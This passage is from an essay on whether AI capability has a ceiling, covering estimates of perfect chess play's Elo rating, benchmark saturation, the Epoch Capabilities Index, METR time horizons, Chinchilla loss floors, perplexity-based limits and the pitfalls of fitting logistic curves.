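More recently, Regan applied the same idea to the best engines in his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He considers it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, for instance by drawing half of its games. If so, the formula gives a maximum lead of 191 points, and no player could be rated higher than the 3,800s. Regan now considers 3,500 to 4,000 a reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

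The same notes give reasons to doubt his straight-line method. A newer fit puts zero error at a rating of only about 3,200, well below the ratings of existing engines. A line based on how often players choose the engine's move reaches 100% agreement at a rating above 5,000. But strong engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time, so there is no reason to expect 100% agreement from a perfect player. Regan also warns that his data become too noisy above 3,100, because the engine that grades the moves is only about that strong.

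In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) puts the ceiling on chess ratings at about 4,000. Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, believes that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a player rated 4,000 could steer any game to that result. Nobody could then raise their rating further by beating such players. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling if chess is a draw, which nobody has proved. But Friedel doesn't show how he calculated 4,000, and much of his article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions.

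One of Friedel's readers replied that around 2010 he had calculated a ceiling of about 3,800 by extrapolating the share of draws between computers as they became stronger and had more computing time. But a straight line through the draw rates of both humans and engines reaches 100% at about 5,240. The two estimates use much the same idea but differ by more than 1,400 points.

Cruder calculations give even higher figures. One extrapolates the benefit of looking further ahead. In an experiment with the engine Houdini, each extra ply of search (one move by one player) was worth about 66 points, and a search of 20 plies corresponded to a rating of about 2,894. If most games end within 80 plies, an engine that could see to the end would have a rating of

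2,894 + 60 × 66.3 ≈ 6,870

This assumes that the sixtieth extra ply helps as much as the first, which is unlikely because a stronger engine makes fewer mistakes for a deeper search to correct.

Another approach starts from a chess player who moves at random. Suppose there are 35 legal moves in each position, a game lasts 40 moves, and only one move at each turn preserves the draw. The random player finds all 40 correct moves with probability (1/35)^40, or less than once in 10^61 games. These draws limit a perfect player's lead over the random player to about 25,000 Elo points. A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves would draw far more often. If such a player is no stronger than Magnus Carlsen was at his peak rating of 2,882, a perfect player's rating is at most about 10,600. Both figures are upper limits rather than estimates, since many positions have several moves that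 preserve the draw.

Most of these results also change with the assumed length of a game. Games between computers tend to last about 64 moves rather than 40.

| Method | Perfect rating, 40-move games | Perfect rating, 64-move games |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating draw rates | 5,240 | 5,240 |
| Extrapolating search depth | 6,870 | 10,050 |
| Random choice among three sensible moves | at most 10,600 | at most 15,200 |
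| Random choice among all legal moves | at most 25,000 | at most 40,000 |

The rules of chess are the same in both columns, so a method whose answer moves by thousands of points when one doubtful assumption changes is a poor guide to the ceiling. Regan's range of 3,500 to 4,000 is more credible because it depends on a shorter extrapolation, from the best existing engines, but it still relies on a guess about how those engines would do against a perfect player.

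### A perfect player has no single rating

Even a complete solution of chess would not settle the argument. If perfect play leads to a draw, a perfect player can often choose between many moves that all preserve the draw. A player who chose among them at random would never lose, but it would often give up small advantages. Stockfish could probably draw with it almost every time, so the two would have similar ratings. Against weaker players, Stockfish might win more often than the perfect player.

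A different perfect player could choose whichever drawing move was hardest for its opponent to answer. It would win more games and earn a higher rating, though neither perfect player would ever make a mistake in the strict sense.

A player who knew its opponent's weaknesses might do better than perfect play by making a move that loses to flawless defence, if it knew this opponent would not find that defence. One version of the chess engine Leela, trained to start without its queen, wins most of its games even against strong humans who could easily beat Stockfish if it also started without its queen. Stockfish is better at ordinary chess but worse at setting traps for people.

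The Elo formula can't fully represent such cases. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more reliably. In rock-paper-scissors, as Jones notes, this assumption fails completely and ratings don't predict who will win. Chess fits the assumption much better, but a single number still can't describe how well a perfect player would do against every kind of opponent. Perfect play sets an exact limit on quality, but a perfect player's rating depends on who its opponents are and how it chooses among moves that are equally good under perfect play.

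### Engines are still improving

The best chess engines are still improving. Stockfish 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 Elo points over the previous version, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44. A 44-point lead means an expected score of about 56%. The developers measured these gains in games between successive versions, so the improvement against other opponents may be smaller.

Current engine ratings can appear to refute some estimates of the ceiling. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games. In February, it had rated Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The Fischer Random rating is above the level that Friedel said nobody would ever exceed.

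But these lists cover only games between engines, so their scales can drift from the one used for people. An engine can be rated 4,103 in one pool even if the ceiling in another is 4,000. For the same reason, subtracting the top human rating from Stockfish's doesn't measure its lead over people. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives that top rating as Carlsen's 2,804 in December 2026.

### How long AI took to pass through the human range

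If human champions had been close to the limit in chess, engines should have improved more slowly as they approached champion level, but there is no sign that they did. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to rise from 1,300, the level of a casual player, to 2,800, or about 38 points a year. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best engine passed the highest human rating in 2006, with 2,902, and the best engine of July 2020 had 3,558. That is a gain of about 47 points a year, so engines improved at least as fast after passing the human champions as before. The comparison is approximate because the ratings come from different sources.

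AI Impacts first estimated that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) later estimated that they took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. Chess programs took 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. Go programs then kept improving quickly. In October 2017, DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. By the Elo formula, this was a gain of about 360 points in five months.

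The gap between the best humans and perfect play therefore seems to vary greatly from game to game. Tinsley was probably close to perfect play in checkers. The best chess players are at least several hundred Elo points below it, and the best Go players are well over a thousand points below AlphaGo Zero, which was not perfect either. Being a world champion is thus a poor guide to how much better it is possible to play.

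The long passage through the human range also bears on an older dispute. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander's 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, describes Yudkowsky's view that a village idiot and Einstein belong at almost the same point on the scale of intelligence, far above a chimpanzee, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Most people instead imagine a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein spaced fairly evenly along that scale. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that had taken decades to reach the village idiot's level could then pass Einstein's almost immediately.

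Board games seem to contradict this, since programs spent decades between weak and excellent human play. AI Impacts suggests that similar brains can perform so differently because harmful mutations appear in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, even if the machine was very hard to design. Alexander suggests that the brain may also be badly suited to chess, so most people use only a small part of its power when they play. He finds neither explanation fully satisfying and considers a third possibility, that the human range is immense compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

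Training probably accounts for much of the apparent width of the range. A beginner rated 800 and a champion rated 2,800 differ mainly in how many years they have spent on chess. If everyone had trained intensively since childhood, the range would be much narrower. If it ran from 2,300 to 2,800, chess programs improving by about 40 points a year would have crossed it in 12 or 13 years, which is much faster than four decades but still gradual.

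Results from other fields are just as varied. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a video game, but only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying images. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only sixteen months after gold-medal scores in a school competition. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture, even though a human expert guided the proof. The decades that AI spent on board games are therefore weak evidence that it will move slowly through the human range in other fields.

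### When there is always a bigger board

Board games have ceilings that are unusually easy to reach because the rules never change, a program can play millions of practice games against itself, and every game ends with a clear result, which can't be better than a win. In science or engineering, a solution can raise new questions, and there may be no best possible medicine or machine to compare the current one with.

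Hex is a simple example of how an activity can be open-ended even if each of its tasks has a perfect solution. No one can do better than perfect play on a given board, but the board can always be made larger. A player who has mastered the 9×9 game can move on to 10×10, then 11×11, and never run out of harder games. If the problems people care about resemble this series of boards, an AI system could reach the ceiling on one problem after another without approaching any final limit.

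The compute needed would still rise steeply. If each step up in board size continued to require seven times more, a thousandfold increase would allow perfect play on boards only three or four steps larger. Progress of this kind would never have to end, but it could become very slow without better methods.

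## Are measures of AI capability levelling off?

Scores on many individual AI tests have levelled off, usually because the best systems are close to full marks. Scores on broader scales, which researchers designed to outlast any single test, were still rising in November 2026, and faster than before late 2024. Language models' error in predicting text must eventually level off, because part of what people write is unpredictable.

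### Tests with a maximum score

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the top models score too close together to be ranked reliably and the best score is near the highest anyone could expect. They call it stagnated if the scores are close together but well below that level. For example, models may all score about 40% because they lack the same skill, and a new training method could separate them again.

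Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks for language models. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. If the result is R, their saturation index is

S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models have equal scores, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to its standard error. To be cautious, the calculation counts a test of 400 questions as having only 20, the square root of 400. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points and the index is 0.95. If the fifth model scores 80% instead, the index is 0.29.

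Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues label high saturation. That count probably overstates how many tests the models have mastered. Two models scoring 42% and 40% on the same 400 questions would give an index of 0.98, even though both would have answered most of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

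Older benchmarks were saturated slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret had no detectable effect on saturation, though only eight of the benchmarks had secret questions. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, and the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark lasted 14 months.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can stop being informative before any model gets a perfect score. Models have to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

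These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. If a tenth of the tasks reject correct solutions, a flawless programmer would score about 90%, and a curve that flattens there shows the limit of the test. A model that remembers the original fix from its training data may pass a faulty task, so it could score above 90% without being a better programmer. The only way to learn why a score has stopped rising is to examine the tasks that models still fail. If those tasks are sound and every company's models fail them, the limit probably lies in the models.

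### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can follow progress for longer by linking many tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An easy test can compare older models, a harder test can compare newer ones, and the scores of models that took both show how much harder the second test is.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope k, the model's expected score is

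1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. For example, Epoch gives a difficulty of 145.4 to both ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so a model needs only about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

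The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Extending the newer trend to 12 November 2026, Epoch predicted a best score of 168, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164 and 174. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous record was 169. A week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which makes it less likely that the record was a fluke.

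The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, so it did not build this rise into the results. If new models stopped doing better on the hard tests, the results would show a plateau.

The index has no maximum, just as Elo ratings have none, but it still depends on a supply of hard tests. By Epoch's formula, a model with 174 points should score more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can't distinguish it from a model with 184. The index can still rank models when one test becomes too easy, but Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every test would get no index value until someone wrote harder questions.

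A rising index may also exaggerate progress at ordinary work, because companies can train their models for the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own workplace. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees. This doesn't show that progress at such work has stopped, because showing that would take repeated measurements over time.

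### METR's time horizon

An index value of 174 means little to anyone who doesn't follow AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more intuitive unit, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human expert an hour.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. Models usually work several times faster than people, but their working time doesn't affect the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a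 horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon grows exponentially, and its doubling time has become shorter. A plateau would first appear as a longer doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time for three periods in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Faisal (2026) reports the latest figure, from METR's update of 20 November 2026, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

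| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

The index and the time horizon are fairly consistent with each other. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The same progress looks linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon, so whether it looks exponential depends as much on the measure as on the AI.

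METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are long enough. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its collection took experts eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks and, in Faisal's account, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

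Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is the figure that matters for a plateau, changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would bias the doubling time.

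A program can check the result of nearly every task in METR's original collection. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also tested models on work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results set a low baseline for such work, but they come from a single date, so nobody can say yet whether models are improving at it, or how fast.

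### Prediction error and its floor

Developers of language models also track a more basic measure called loss. Before a model becomes a chatbot, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Its loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

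Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and looked for a formula that predicts the average loss L. They arrived at what people now call the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A and B are constants that set the size of the two error terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

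Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing. Repeating that step brings the loss closer and closer to E:

| Parameters | Tokens | Computing, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Distance above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
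| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.03 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing roughly halves the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss. On a chart of loss, this would look like a plateau even if every increase brought exactly the expected improvement.

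The position of the floor is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph, refitted the same formula and got a value for E of about 1.82. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two fits give almost the same loss, 1.94 in the original and 1.97 in the new one, but the loss could fall by a further 0.25 under the original fit and only 0.16 under the new one. Under the original fit, a hundredfold increase in computing would bring the loss to 1.81, which is below the new fit's floor. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow, because Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them. Any value of E also applies only to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens.

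A lower limit on loss doesn't necessarily limit useful ability. The limit exists partly because text contains choices that no intelligence could predict. If a story says "the coin landed on", nobody can do better than an even guess at whether the next word is "heads" or "tails". Being unable to predict that word doesn't make a model worse at physics or programming.

The average also hides the tokens that matter most. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by

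ln(99) / 1,000 ≈ 0.005

This is a small fraction of what the Chinchilla law predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing, yet the model has gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. After training models to predict text, companies also use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers to problems. This can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text. The faster rise of the Epoch index since September 2024 came with models trained this way.

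### Perplexity as a legal or voluntary limit

In late 2026, the measurement of prediction error became a policy issue. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, argued in October for limits on how intelligent models may become. Newton observed that a lot depends on how one defines and assesses intelligence.

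On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would be measured in perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. By the Chinchilla law, Chinchilla's perplexity is about 6.9, and no model could get below 5.4 on the same text.

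One advantage of the proposal is that anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate its perplexity on a new text, without writing exam questions or paying experts to answer them. A limit set this way would also still be useful after models reached 100% on some test.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan was the first author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which established that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and computing power increase. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

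These objections arise because loss is an imperfect measure of ability. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in ability if one has had much more training on problem-solving. A company near its limit could use its computing power for such training, making its models more capable while staying within the rules. It could also train a model to predict text slightly worse without making it less useful.

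Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, so they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 500 tokens, its average loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other divides it into 250 tokens, its average loss is 4 and its perplexity is about 55. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character. Kaplan's main objection would remain. It seems decisive against using perplexity alone, but it is less damaging to using perplexity alongside tests of what models can do.

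### What happened after people predicted a plateau

Since 2022, people have announced several times that AI was levelling off. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. He argued that making neural networks larger would not be enough, and that AI would need to combine them with older methods based on symbols and explicit rules. GPT-4 came out a year later and was a clear advance on its predecessor. Marcus has since argued, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), that newer systems confirm his view because they write and run code. That may support his advice on how to build AI, but it doesn't support the claim that progress was hitting a wall.

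In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training, the stage in which models learn to predict text, had plateaued. He was at least partly right about that method. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training that OpenAI released in February 2025, scores 138 on the Epoch index, while o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released two months earlier, scores 143. But many people concluded from the slowdown in pre-training that AI was slowing down, when companies had already found another way to improve their models.

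The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many observers, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Over the next 15 months, the best score on the Epoch index rose from 150 to 174, and the longest time horizon from about two hours to about a working week. In the same month as Newport's article, Greenblatt wrote that he thought progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps, and his assessment has held up better.

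Forecasts of rapid progress have been wrong too. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but they reached it about half a year late. More recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within two months she thought her forecast was much too low. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is close to the top of her range, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

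Reasoning models can work through a problem in thousands of written steps, so their gains might come only from writing more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested this by measuring the model's time horizon when it must answer without writing out any reasoning. The estimate was consistent with 30 minutes. The same forecasters, using data up to April 2026, had not expected this level until the end of the decade. So models have also improved at solving problems without written steps.

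In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) conclude from this history that when a study finds that a model can't do something, the finding applies to that model on that date. They write that since 2019 later models have overcome such limitations within months, though they add that the trend could still stop. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next announcement of a plateau, especially if it rests on one disappointing model. But those failures don't rule out a plateau, since a curve that eventually flattens also rises first.

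### Rising spending and falling costs

A plateau could also come from a shortage of money, chips or electricity. Epoch AI's current view is that exponentially larger investments can lead to large advances in performance. According to the website Globaia, computing for AI grows fivefold a year, which is about 2.3 doublings. If all the progress on the Epoch index came from computing, each doubling would add about 6 points. If computing grew by only 25% a year, the index would then rise by about 2 points a year instead of 14. Most people would call that a plateau, although the cause would be a shortage of resources rather than a limit on intelligence. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because better training methods also contribute to progress.

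Spending can't keep growing at its past rate for very long. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a $100 million training run would become one costing more than $600 billion in ten years. Epoch is more optimistic about the near future. In a report for Google DeepMind, it examined whether computing, power and data could keep up with the trend until 2030, and judged that companies could probably overcome each possible bottleneck.

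The best results are also expensive to produce once a model has been trained. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that model first of 74 on the company's intelligence index and as the most expensive to run, at $26.54 per task. The model generated 275 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 73 million for similar models.

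But the cost of reaching a given level of capability is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 1/750 as much. The average rate would have cut the cost only to about 1/47 over 18 months. Newer models can also be cheaper than the ones they replace. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced a lower price than for version 5.1.

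Spending on AI can rise while the cost of a given level of performance falls, because companies use the savings to run larger models, longer chains of reasoning and more attempts. The price of the best available performance therefore stays high even as last year's best becomes cheap. Falling costs don't show how much further the best performance can rise, because an ability can become cheaper every year without improving. But they make a plateau from lack of money less likely, since a company with a fixed budget could buy more attempts each year.

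## Can a rising curve reveal whether it has a ceiling?

A rising curve cannot show that it will rise forever, and while it is far below a ceiling, it gives little information about how high the ceiling is. Past performance does support more modest conclusions. Athletics is a good test of these because some published estimates of the ultimate records are old enough to compare with later results.

### Any finite record fits both answers

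An ability with no upper bound can pass every level, but a record of past performance covers only the levels already reached. A curve that rises forever and one that flattens just above the latest point can both fit any such record perfectly.

Even a very long record would not show whether a rising score has a ceiling. Suppose a score rises by 1/n at step n, so by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. The total grows ever more slowly but eventually passes every level. If the gain at step n is instead 1/n^1.01, the total can never exceed 101. After a million steps, the first total is about 14.4 and the second about 13.5. A person who saw only one of these scores, measured with slight errors, would find it very hard to tell whether it had a ceiling.

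Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a similar conclusion about much faster growth. He studies what might happen if AI systems design their own successors. In some models of this feedback, capability goes to infinity by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord takes one example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI systems run on computers that they keep improving. If the first doubling of their speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

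If instead no doubling can take less than a month, because somebody has to build the new machines, then only finitely many doublings fit into any finite period, and there is no singularity. Yet the first five doublings would be the same in both cases. Ord concludes that growth over a finite period cannot establish whether an explosion will follow, unless we already know the formula governing the growth. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to reach infinity. The usual view is that something will stop the growth and the formula will then no longer apply.

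### A logistic curve hides its ceiling

One might hope to see a ceiling approaching, because growth should slow down first. On a logistic curve, this warning comes late. The height of the curve at time t is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, the time at which the curve reaches half of L. Well before the midpoint, the curve almost matches the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). At every moment it lies below this exponential by the same percentage that it has reached of its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, at 5% it is 5% below, and at the midpoint it is half as high.

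The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start out almost the same.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

In year 5 the three curves differ by about 3%, although one ceiling is ten times higher than the other and the exponential has none. AI measures are rarely precise enough to detect such a difference. For example, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than twelve times the lower end. A logistic curve goes from 5% of its ceiling to half of it in just over four of its early doubling times. At METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 110 days, that would take about 15 months.

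Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why fitting S-shaped (sigmoid) curves produces bad forecasts. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about what will eventually slow growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same problem for logistic growth. When the data came only from the early and middle parts of the curve, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide.

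In one test, Sandberg and his co-authors took five slightly noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 if they also supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because it allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2 and treated them all as equally likely beforehand. Its average estimate would have been 1 without any data.

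The problem is worse if the curve may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a type of curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Even infinitely many exact measurements from the first part would not reveal the ceiling. They also simulated two epidemics that differed in how immune people were and how quickly they became infectious. Case numbers were the same for 18 days, then diverged sharply.

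Real forecasts have failed in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Forecasters have announced an imminent global peak many times since, but production was still increasing when Sandberg and his co-authors wrote in 2021. In July 2020 a paper predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. Little more than a year later, the total was at least ten times higher than predicted. Both curves certainly had a ceiling, since the world's oil and population are finite.

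These errors tend to make the ceiling too low. Fitted curves usually place the midpoint close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Sigmoids behaving badly* therefore recommends treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a minimum. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

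Forecasts of AI progress provide a recent example. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Since a logistic ceiling is twice the height at the midpoint, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes that August, the fit implied a ceiling of about four and a half hours at most. In February 2026, the month the paper appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the confidence interval for its horizon, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling. By November the longest horizon was about a working week, or nine times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

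The logistic curve had fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. This comparison favours whichever curve fits the newest models. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon is an error of 12 minutes, while a 50% miss on a four-minute horizon is an error of 2 minutes, and squaring makes the first count 36 times as much as the second. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which treats equal percentage errors alike. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. They also write that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. They were right that exponential forecasts are fragile, but their logistic curve proved even more fragile.

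### The same progress on different scales

The choice of scale can change the shape of a curve. Ord points out that Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one will beat the other, so a lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength. If chess engines gain 40 points a year, a chart of their ratings shows a straight line, while an equally correct chart of their strength shows exponential growth of about 26% a year.

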